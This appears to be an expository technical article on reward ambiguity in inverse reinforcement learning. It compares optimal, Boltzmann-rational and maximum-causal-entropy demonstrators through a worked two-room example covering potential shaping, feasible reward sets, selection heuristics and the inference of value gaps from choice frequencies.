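# Reward ambiguity under optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators

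## Demonstrators, rewards and what it means for a reward to be ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective, expressed as a numerical reward, from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms for solving it. Some people use IRL to make a machine copy a skilled performer, and for them the reward is only a means. Others want the reward itself, to learn what an animal, a poker opponent or a person is trying to achieve. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an imitator can do well with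 a reward that misstates the performer's aims, but such a reward would mislead anyone who wants to know those aims.

Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In a certain state, an expert always picks an action that leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert might like the state it is already in, or it might like one of the other two. All three explanations are reasonable, and watching the expert for longer does not help to choose between them. Ng and Russell named this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the task they studied. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot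 recover the reward.

Which rewards fit the observed behavior depends on how we assume the demonstrator, the agent being observed, turns rewards into actions. An observer who believes the demonstrator never errs will draw different conclusions from a rare action than one who expects occasional mistakes.

### Rewards, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition, and a discount γ. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so a γ below 1 makes distant rewards matter less and keeps the total finite even if the process never ends.

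Most calculations depend only on r(s,a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, averaged over the possible next states.

A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of each action. Its value V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards, and its Q-value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy only afterwards. The two quantities determine each other through the Bellman equations:

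Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

Stars mark the versions that assume the best possible continuation. Here the agent takes a maximum where it previously took an average:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a)

The optimal advantage Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is never positive, because V*(s) is the Q-value of the best action in state s. Its absolute value, called the action's value gap, is how far the action's Q-value lies below V*(s).

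In the IRL problem, an observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount, and sees the demonstrator's policy π. The observer does not know the reward and must find one that could have led the demonstrator to π.

### A task with two rooms

A very small task can show how the demonstrators differ. From the start state, the action left leads to room A and the action right leads to room B, and neither move gives a reward. In room A, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 0. In room B, both actions give 1.9. The episode then ends, and the end state has value 0. The discount factor is γ = 1, and returns stay finite because every episode lasts exactly two steps.

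| State | Action | Reward r | Leads to | Q* | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0 | room A | 2 | 0 |
| Start | right | 0 | room B | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Room A | first | 2 | end | 2 | 0 |
| Room A | second | 0 | end | 0 | 2 |
| Room B | first | 1.9 | end | 1.9 | 0 |
| Room B | second | 1.9 | end | 1.9 | 0 |

We find the Q-values by working backwards. Nothing follows the action taken in a room, so Q* there equals the reward. The optimal value is 2 in room A and 1.9 in room B, and these are the Q-values of left and right. An optimal agent therefore goes left and takes the first action in room A. In room B, either action is optimal.

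The margin at the start is only 0.1, and it depends on playing room A correctly. A mistake in room A reduces the return by 2, while no mistake is possible in room B.

### Three demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = V*(s)

Ng and Russell's algorithms extract a reward from behaviour under this assumption of optimality. The assumption does not determine how the demonstrator chooses between equally good actions. In room B, an optimal demonstrator might always take the first action, always take the second, or toss a coin. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions tie, so it fits any behaviour. The observer can infer more if it may assume that the demonstrator shows all its best actions. An optimal demonstrator is maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. An observer who knows this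 can infer that any action the demonstrator never takes is strictly worse than those it takes.

People make mistakes, though, and under strict optimality a single observed mistake refutes every reward for which the action really was inferior. Ramachandran and Amir introduced a more forgiving model in 2007: the higher the Q* of an action, the likelier the expert is to choose it, with the likelihood growing exponentially. A demonstrator of this kind is Boltzmann-rational, and its policy is

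π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The right-hand side is a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into probabilities, with larger numbers getting higher probabilities. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply the probabilities respond to value. When β is near zero, all actions are almost equally likely, and when it is large, inferior actions are rare. Ramachandran and Amir described β as a degree of confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. They called 1/β the temperature, as in physics, whereas Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature. In the two-room task, β = 1.

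Subtracting V*(s) from every Q-value in a state multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the formula can use optimal advantages instead of Q-values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write it this way in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice in a state therefore depends only on the differences between the Q-values there.

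There is something odd about this demonstrator. It errs at every step, yet it rates each action by Q*, as if it would never err again. The maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator avoids the mismatch by treating randomness as part of the objective. It comes from Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a doctoral thesis, and from a conference paper of the same year by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The demonstrator maximises the expected value of

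Σ_t γᵗ [ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α says how much reward the demonstrator would give up for a unit of it.

The solution takes only a few lines. Suppose that the actions in some state are worth q₁, …, qₙ, counting all later rewards and bonuses, and that the demonstrator picks probabilities pᵢ to maximise Σ pᵢqᵢ + αH(p). Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives pᵢ proportional to exp(qᵢ/α). This is a softmax with β = 1/α. Putting those probabilities back into the objective gives the value of being in the state:

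(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(βqᵢ)

This expression takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation. The Q-value that results is the soft Q-value, and the policy is a softmax over it:

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ_soft(s′,b)) ]

π(a|s) = exp(βQ_soft(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_soft(s,b))

The recursion has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so each reward gives exactly one MCE policy. The soft value of a state is at least the value of its best action, and when two actions are equally good it exceeds that value by (log 2)/β. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, an MCE demonstrator therefore prefers states that offer more options, other things being equal.

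Skalse and Abate explain why someone might behave like this with the example of a traveller choosing between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection but slower otherwise. A perfect planner might take the connections, but someone with ordinary limitations may well prefer the direct train because the faster plan is sensitive to mistakes. They think that an entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

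Both noisy demonstrators apply a softmax with the same β, but to different numbers. A third kind, the own-value softmax demonstrator, could apply a softmax to the Q-values of its own noisy policy, foreseeing its later slips but getting no bonus for them. But Skalse and Abate report that most current IRL algorithms assume an optimal, a Boltzmann-rational or an MCE demonstrator. They also warn that all three are simple models of something very complicated, and that human data differ observably from data that researchers generate under these assumptions.

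### Changing a reward without changing the behaviour

Two ways of altering a reward come up constantly in the analysis of ambiguity. Potential shaping adds to each transition the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, with the restriction that Φ is 0 wherever the episode ends. It amounts to paying the agent an advance on entering a state and taking the advance back when it leaves. In the two-room task, let Φ be 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere:

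- Going left now pays 0 + 1 = 1, and the two actions in room A pay 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1.
- The totals are as before: 1 + 1 = 2 for left and then the first action, 1 − 1 = 0 for left and then the second.

The same cancellation happens in general. Along any path the added terms telescope, because the potential added on reaching a state is subtracted at the next step, and only −Φ of the first state remains. Every path from a given state s therefore changes by the same amount, so the value of s and all its Q-values fall by Φ(s), and the value gaps do not change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning with hints, and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. The same theorem is a problem for an observer trying to infer a reward from behaviour, since each choice of Φ yields another reward that fits.

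S′-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, moves reward around between the possible next states while leaving the average r(s,a) alone. Suppose that an action leads to state x or state y with probability ½ each:

- With rewards of 4 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, r = ½·4 + ½·0 = 2.
- With rewards of 1 for reaching x and 3 for reaching y, r = ½·1 + ½·3 = 2.

An agent that cares about expected totals has no reason to act differently under the two rewards. S′-redistribution also allows arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that cannot occur, because these carry no weight in the average. It changes nothing if rewards are written as r(s,a) from the outset, which is the main convenience of that notation. However, Skalse and Abate explain that the equivalence holds only for one set of transition probabilities. If the chance of reaching x rises to 0.9, the first reward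 in the example averages 3.6 and the second 1.2, and an agent might now act differently under the two.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping when the task never ends and γ is below 1. If Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals (1 − γ)·c/(1 − γ) = c. The agent receives the extra c at every step no matter what it does, so it gains nothing by changing its behavior.

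That argument fails when the agent controls when the task ends. In a single-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose stopping gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, while continuing gives −1 and returns to the same state. The best policy is to stop at once. If we add 2 to both rewards, stopping gives 2 once, while continuing gives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy is then never to stop, because the agent receives the added 2 at every step it continues. The change is not a legitimate shaping under the definition, because the potential −c/(1 − γ) is not 0 at the end of the episode.

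The two-room task ends, but every path has two steps, so adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds 2c to every path's total. The constant is still a shaping, with Φ equal to −2c at the start, −c in both rooms and 0 at the end. Whether the agent can affect the number of steps in an episode matters more than whether the episode ends.

### The invariance partition

These examples suggest a general way to describe ambiguity, and Skalse and colleagues supply it. Treat a demonstrator model as a function f that takes a reward and returns a policy. The transition probabilities, the discount and, for the noisy demonstrators, β are all fixed parts of f. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under the model if

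f(R₁) = f(R₂)

This sorts all possible rewards into classes, which together form the invariance partition of f. An observer who sees the demonstrator's policy and uses the right model can narrow the search to the class containing the true reward, but no further.

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are functions because each reward yields one policy. Under the optimal model, a reward can yield several policies when actions tie for best. Skalse and Abate therefore ignore how often an optimal demonstrator picks each of its best actions, reasoning that those frequencies normally carry no information about the reward. The maximally supportive demonstrator then corresponds to the function that returns the full set of best actions for each state. For the two-room task, this function returns left at the start, the first action in room A and both actions in room B.

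Different demonstrators partition the same space of rewards into different classes, some finer than others. Doubling every reward in the two-room task leaves the best actions unchanged, so the original reward and its double share a class under the optimal model. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β fixed at 1, doubling the rewards doubles the value gaps between actions and makes inferior actions rarer. This changes the policy, so the two rewards fall into separate classes.

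A large class of indistinguishable rewards is a problem only when its members imply different answers to something the observer wants to know. If the observer only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward with the same optimal actions as the true reward will do.

The invariance partition assumes unlimited data, so that the demonstrator's policy is known exactly. With a finite record, the observer can only estimate the action probabilities, and rewards from neighbouring classes remain plausible too. The partition also does not determine which member of a class an algorithm should report, so the choice needs a criterion beyond the behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from inferior ones. Ramachandran and Amir put a prior probability distribution over rewards and updated it with the observations.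 Within a class the observations favour no reward over another, so the rewards' relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

Knowing the exact policy includes knowing what the demonstrator would do in states it may never visit. An optimal demonstrator in the two-room task always goes left, so no recording, however long, would show how it acts in room B. Skalse and colleagues therefore analyse recorded trajectories separately. They find that trajectories constrain the reward in unvisited states much less than the exact policy does, but the reward in room B still can't be so high that going right would have been the better choice. The noisy demonstrators take every action with some probability, so a long enough record of either one covers both rooms.

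## Finding the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator

An observer who knows an optimal demonstrator's whole policy can easily find one reward that fits, because a reward of zero fits any policy. Finding every fitting reward is almost as easy, since one formula generates all of them and no others.

### Two free choices

The observer first picks a value V(s) for every state. Any numbers will do, except that an end state must have value 0. The observer then picks a penalty g(s,a) for every action in every state. The penalty must be zero for the actions the demonstrator takes, and for the others it may be zero or any positive number. The reward is

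r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s,a)

To see why such a reward always fits, move the middle term to the other side:

r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s) − g(s,a)

The left side is the value of taking action a if the next state is worth V(s′). It never exceeds V(s), because g is never negative, and it equals V(s) for every action the demonstrator takes, where g = 0. The maximum over actions is therefore V(s), so V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 or every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In either case, V is the optimal value function V* of the new reward, Q*(s,a) = V(s) − g(s,a), and the demonstrated actions are optimal.

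Conversely, the procedure finds every reward that fits. Given such a reward, with optimal value functions V* and Q*, let V = V* and g = V* − Q*. The value gap g is never negative, and it is zero for the demonstrated actions because they are optimal. The Bellman equation Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] then rearranges into the formula.

The proof also shows that V is the optimal value function of the finished reward and g is its value gap. Changing V alone is potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the change. Changing g alters how bad the rejected actions are, and optimal behaviour shows only that they are no better than the chosen ones.

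### Three other rewards for the two-room task

Let the demonstrator in the two-room task go left, take the first action in room A and, whenever someone places it in room B, take sometimes one action and sometimes the other. Write r(left) and r(right) for the rewards of the two moves, and r(A1), r(A2), r(B1) and r(B2) for the rewards in the rooms. A reward fits exactly when

r(A1) ≥ r(A2)

r(B1) = r(B2)

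r(left) + r(A1) ≥ r(right) + r(B1)

These conditions leave a lot of room. The table sets three other fitting rewards beside the original one.

| | Original | Constant | Toll | Taste for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Going right | 0 | 1 | −101 | 0 |
| Room A, first action | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room A, second action | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Room B, either action | 1.9 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
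| Best total via left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Best total via right | 1.9 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The toll column comes from setting V = 0 at the start and in room A, V = 100 in room B, and a penalty of 1 on each of the two rejected actions. The formula then gives r(right) = 0 − 100 − 1 = −101. Under this reward, being in room B is worth 100, but the move into it loses 101. Under the taste for left, the demonstrator values the move itself and cares little about what happens in the rooms. Under the constant reward, all its actions are equally good.

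All four rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, and someone who only wants that behaviour in the same building could use any of them except the constant, which gives a new agent no reason to prefer one action over another. But the rewards can lead to different behaviour if the building changes. If the corridors are swapped, so that left leads to room B and right to room A, an agent with the original reward now goes right, to get 2 instead of 1.9. An agent with the toll reward goes left and collects 100 without giving anything up. An agent with the taste for left also goes left, and one with the constant reward is still indifferent.

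### Ng and Russell's condition and the feasible reward set

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the fitting rewards for a narrower case, in which the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

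(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the vector of state rewards and I is the identity matrix. Row s of the matrix P_a holds the probabilities of the next states after action a in state s, and P_π does the same for the demonstrator's own actions. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The condition is therefore P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state, so the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for all actions.

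The inequality follows from the general procedure. If r(s,a) must equal R(s) for every action, the observer can no longer choose g freely. A zero penalty on the demonstrated action forces R = V − γP_πV. Putting this into the formula for any other action gives

g(s,a) = γ[(P_πV)(s) − (P_aV)(s)]

and requiring g ≥ 0 gives Ng and Russell's inequality.

In the two-room task, both actions in room A end the episode, so they have the same return under any state reward. A state reward therefore cannot explain why the demonstrator never takes the second action. The only remaining condition on the reward is R(A) ≥ R(B).

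The inequalities are linear in the reward, so the average of two fitting rewards also fits. If each reward value has an upper and a lower limit, the fitting rewards form what Amin and Singh describe as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, which standard linear programming can search. The same holds for rewards on state-action pairs.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, extended the characterisation to rewards that depend on the action. They call the set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal the feasible reward set, and they describe it explicitly with the formula above, written in operator notation. One term contains the penalties, and only the expert's policy determines where these may be positive. The other is V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which depends on the environment but not on the policy. They treat an IRL algorithm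 as a choice function that takes the environment and the policy and returns one member of the feasible set.

If the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong, then for given V and g the inferred reward is off by γ times the resulting error in E[V(s′)]. This error can differ greatly between rewards that fit the same demonstrator. Suppose the observer believes that going right always leads to room B, when one time in ten it leads to room A. With the original values of 2 and 1.9, the expected next value is 1.91 instead of 1.9, and r(right) is off by 0.01. With the toll values of 0 and 100, the expected next value is 90 instead of 100, and r(right) is off by 10, a thousand times as much.

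Metelli and colleagues also wanted to use the inferred reward in a second environment, which required them to assume that every reward feasible in the first is also feasible in the second. Swapping the corridors violates this assumption. They considered the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the alternatives are.

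*Reward Compatibility* (2025) questions how useful the feasible set is, calling it a mere theoretical tool because it is infinite and no algorithm can output all of it. The paper also objects that the framework treats every reward outside the set as equally wrong, and it proposes a graded measure of error instead. The first objection seems less serious when the observer knows the environment and the policy, because the observer can then test whether a given reward belongs to the set by computing the value gaps and checking that they are zero for the demonstrator's actions. The second is stronger, because a reward fails this test whether it makes the demonstrator's action 0.001 or 1,000 worse than the best action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible-set approach to demonstrators that are not optimal.

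### Two readings of "optimal"

The procedure allows a zero penalty on an action that the demonstrator never takes. This is correct if "optimal" means only that the demonstrator always takes some best action. Under this weak definition, the demonstrator may never take an action because it is worse or because they happened to choose an equally good one.

The weak reading allows degenerate rewards, under which every policy is optimal. One example is a constant reward k in a task that never ends, which fits with V = k/(1 − γ) in every state and all penalties equal to zero. Amin and Singh point out that even experiments in new environments cannot rule it out, because an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does might do anything.

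Excluding constants would not solve the problem, because any V gives a degenerate reward if g is zero everywhere. In the two-room task, suppose V is 0 at the start, −50 in room A and 70 in room B. The reward is then 50 for going left, −70 for going right, −50 for both actions in room A and 70 for both in room B. The rewards along every path add up to 0, even though the individual values seem to show strong preferences. An observer can detect such a reward only by computing the value gaps.

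On the strong reading, the demonstrator is maximally supportive, so an action that it never takes must be worse and g has to be strictly positive there. The conditions for the two-room task become

r(A1) > r(A2)

r(B1) = r(B2)

r(left) + r(A1) > r(right) + r(B1)

The strong reading rules out the constant reward, which would fit only a demonstrator who uses every action in every state. The toll and the taste for left still fit, because even a penalty of 0.01 is enough. The original reward divided by a million also fits, so the strong reading allows nonzero rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

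This extra power depends on an assumption that real demonstrators may well violate. For example, a person in room B might always take the first action out of habit, although both actions are worth 1.9. Under the strong reading, the observer would conclude that the first action is worth more and reject the true reward. The weak reading keeps the true reward in the set, along with the zero reward and many others.

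Under the weak reading, an observer can also go wrong by missing an action that the demonstrator occasionally takes. The observer may then penalize that action and accept rewards that do not fit. Metelli and colleagues found that, when the environment is known, an observer who identifies one action the demonstrator takes in each state can be sure of keeping every reward that fits. The observer must identify all the actions the demonstrator takes in each state to be sure of rejecting every reward that does not fit. These requirements are the same if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state.

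### Why the weak reading gives no partition

The weak reading cannot produce an invariance partition because the sets of rewards that fit different policies all contain the zero reward and therefore overlap.

Sharing an optimal policy does not make two rewards equivalent, because the relation is not transitive. In the two-room task, the original reward shares an optimal policy with the zero reward, and the zero reward shares one with the negative of the original. But the original and its negative share none, because an optimal policy must take the first action in room A under the original reward and the other action under its negative.

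The strong reading avoids this problem because every reward determines one set of best actions in each state, and two rewards are in the same class when they give the same set in every state. The two-room task has three states with two actions each, so the set of best actions in each state can contain the first action, the second or both. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 classes, and every reward for the task falls into exactly one of them.

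Skalse and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. A maximally supportive optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, which they define as follows. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if there is a function Ψ of the states with

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Call Ψ the value function V and the difference between the two sides the penalty g, and this is the construction above with strictly positive penalties. S′-redistribution comes along for free, because only the average over next states appears.

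The set of all optimal policies has exactly the same invariances, so this ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment.

### States that the demonstrator never visits

If the observer has only recordings of the two-room task, which never include room B, the equality r(B1) = r(B2) disappears. On the strong reading two conditions remain:

r(A1) > r(A2)

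r(left) + r(A1) > r(right) + max(r(B1), r(B2))

Skalse and colleagues describe this case with a more general transformation. In visited states, the actions with zero penalty must be exactly those the demonstrator takes, while in unvisited states the observer may choose any non-empty set of actions. The formula is the same and still links visited states to unvisited ones. If the observer gives room B a reward of 1,000, the reward for going right must be low enough that going left is still better. If a state cannot be reached from any starting state, no such compensation is necessary and its reward is completely unconstrained.

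The observer's information about room B is also one-sided. If the observer knows from another source that the two moves have zero reward, both actions in room B must have rewards less than r(A1), but there is no lower limit. The rewards in room B could be 1.9, or its second action could have a very large negative reward.

Some papers, including *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), define feasible rewards so that they can favour a different action from the expert's in states that the expert visits with probability zero. A demonstrator who would take the first action in room B then counts as optimal even if the second yields more reward, because it never enters room B and the mistake doesn't reduce its return from the start state. This definition is harmless if the observer wants to predict the demonstrator's return, but risky if the observer plans to start a new agent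 in room B.

A cautious observer might keep only the rewards that fit however the demonstrator would behave in the missing states. Under the weak reading, this requires r(B1) = r(B2), since the demonstrator might take either action. The same caution can rule out far more in larger tasks. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) studies an observer who must learn both the environment and the demonstrator's behavior from a fixed dataset. If the dataset misses at least one state at every stage of the task, the rewards certain to fit are all "almost-constant". The paper argues that learning the feasible set in this setting is unrealistic unless the data cover the full space.

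### Rules for picking one reward

Ng and Russell choose among the fitting rewards by maximising the total of the gaps g, a rule known as maximum margin. Doubling a reward doubles its gaps, so the problem has no solution until the observer limits the size of the rewards. A Brown University lecture (2024) lists that limit and an optional second term, which subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The second term favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most places.

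The rule is easy to apply to the two-room task. We restrict every reward to between −2 and 2, keep the equality in room B, and add the gap at the start to the gap in room A. The best choice of rewards depends on λ.

| Sparsity weight λ | Left | Right | A, first | A, second | B, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
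| above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With little weight on sparsity, the observer assigns room B the lowest reward the limits allow, although its true reward is 1.9, nearly as high as that of the best action in the task. A weight between 1 and 2 gets room A exactly right and room B wrong, and a weight above 2 gives the zero reward again. The demonstrator's policy is the same in all four rows, so the differences come entirely from the limit of 2 and the weight λ, both of which the observer chose.

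Ramachandran and Amir proposed replacing the hard rule with degrees of belief, starting from a prior distribution over rewards. For example, an observer might know that the moves give no reward and that the first action in room A gives a reward of 2, but not know the single reward that both actions in room B give. If the observer's prior for that reward is uniform from −10 to 10, seeing the demonstrator go left rules out rewards above 2, and the average of the remaining values is −4. With a uniform prior from 0 to 10, the same observation gives an average of 1. The behaviour sets the cut-off at 2 in both cases, so the averages differ only because the priors do.

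Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list many more such heuristics, including feature matching and several entropy criteria, and note that none of them guarantees the true reward. An observer may still have good reasons to believe that rewards are sparse, or that walking down a corridor is neither pleasant nor painful, and can use these beliefs to shrink the set. But these beliefs are assumptions about the reward and need a separate justification, since the demonstrator's behaviour supports every member of the set equally well.

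Sometimes it hardly matters which of the fitting rewards is chosen. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, yet its policy performs almost as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so two policies that collect the same expected total of each feature earn the same expected return, whatever the weights.

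An observer who needs the reward itself can learn more about it by watching the demonstrator in a different environment. Amin and Singh show that if the observer can choose the transition probabilities freely, a few well-chosen environments determine any non-constant state reward up to scale and an added constant. In the two-room task, swapping the corridors already helps. If the demonstrator now goes right, the reward must satisfy r(right) + r(A1) ≥ r(left) + r(B1). The toll reward fails this test because the first sum is −101 and the second is 100. The taste for left also fails, with sums of 0 and 5.

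## Reading value gaps from the frequency of inferior actions

Swapping the corridors helps because it makes the demonstrator choose again under different conditions. An observer can also learn more in the original building if the demonstrator makes mistakes there and makes them less often when they lose more reward.

### A single choice

In room A, each action's Q-value is just its reward, so the Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators behave identically. With β = 1, they take the first action with probability

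e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881

and the second with probability 0.119. To work backwards from these frequencies, the observer divides one softmax probability by the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

The left side is the log-odds of action a against action b. In room A it equals log(0.881/0.119) = 2, so with β = 1 the first action is worth 2 more than the second. In room B the two actions are equally frequent, so the log-odds and the value gap are both 0. An optimal demonstrator would take the first action in room A every time, whether the gap were 0.01 or 1,000.

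The formula gives only differences, so rewards of 12 and 10 fit the behaviour in room A as well as 2 and 0. The observer also needs to know β, since a gap of 1 with β = 2 produces the same frequencies as a gap of 2 with β = 1. The frequencies themselves have to be estimated. In a hundred visits to room A, the demonstrator might take the second action 9 times or 15 times, which would suggest a gap of 2.3 or 1.7, and the estimates get worse when mistakes are very rare. In the start state, the log-odds give a difference between Q-values, which include rewards received later in the rooms, so the observer must know how the demonstrator values the future before turning that difference into rewards.

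A less rational demonstrator can be more useful than a perfectly rational one. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) give the example of two people comparing options A and B, where A is slightly better. A perfectly rational person always picks A, so the learner finds out which option is better but not by how much. If a less rational person usually picks A but sometimes picks B, the learner can infer that the gap is small. Their algorithm chooses which person to ask, and they found that asking the less rational one is often more informative. But the algorithm has to know each person's rationality parameter β in advance, because otherwise an occasional B could mean either that the gap is small or that the person is careless.

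### Where the softmax comes from

Psychologists studied this choice rule long before anyone used it for IRL. In 1959, Duncan Luce proposed what is now called Luce's choice axiom, which says that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If someone picks coffee twice as often as tea, adding milk to the menu may make both less likely, but coffee must remain twice as likely as tea. It follows that each option has a positive weight v and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Setting v = exp(βQ) gives the softmax.

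That last step is a separate assumption, and the observer's conclusions depend on it. Luce's axiom would also hold if v were Q itself, in which case an action worth twice as much would be twice as likely to be chosen. An observer who assumed this would conclude from the frequencies in room A that the first action is worth 7.4 times as much as the second, rather than worth 2 more.

The exponential has a better justification in an older theory. In 1927, Louis Thurstone suggested that people perceive the value of each option with a random error and pick whichever seems best at that moment. Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Suppose that the errors are independent and that each is below x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). This is the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential. The softmax follows in three steps:

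- Convert each perceived value U into T = exp(−βU). The option with the highest U has the lowest T.
- With Gumbel errors, T behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any moment, at an average rate of exp(βQ).
- Among several such alarms, the probability that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. With these rates, that is the softmax.

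Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that error distributions other than the Gumbel can agree with Luce's axiom for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel does once people also choose among three. Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker requirement. If someone can have one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the probability of picking coffee should stay the same when there are five identical servings of each. Among Thurstone's models, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this.

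The requirement does not cover duplicating only one of the drinks, and in that case the softmax can mislead an observer. Suppose room A had two identical actions with reward 0. The demonstrator would take one or the other with a total probability of 2/9.39 = 0.213, up from 0.119. An observer who counts the copies separately still infers a gap of 2 between the first action and each copy. An observer who counts them as a single action infers a gap of log(0.787/0.213) = 1.3. The inferred gap therefore depends on whether the observer and the demonstrator divide behaviour into the same actions.

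### Mistakes that do not depend on their cost

The frequency of a demonstrator's mistakes reveals the size of a value gap only if it depends on that size. Suppose a demonstrator picks an action at random with probability 0.238 and otherwise takes the best one. In room A it takes the second action with probability 0.238/2 = 0.119, as the softmax demonstrators do. But it would do the same if the second action were worth 0.001 less than the first, or 1,000 less. If the room had three actions, it would take the two inferior ones equally often, even if one were much worse than the other.

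An observer who knows that errors occur at a fixed rate therefore learns which actions are best but nothing about the value gaps between actions. A maximally supportive optimal demonstrator reveals the same information in the states it visits. But random errors take the demonstrator into room B, which an optimal one never enters, so the observer also learns that the actions there are equally good.

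Skalse and colleagues make the same point about people who compare whole trajectories. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, while comparisons with softmax noise also reveal the differences, so the noisy data leave less ambiguity. They warn that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds of noise.

Even when mistakes do depend on their cost, the observer needs the right formula. Thurstone tentatively assumed normally distributed errors, which give the probit model. If the better of two actions has frequency p, the gap is then

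gap = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

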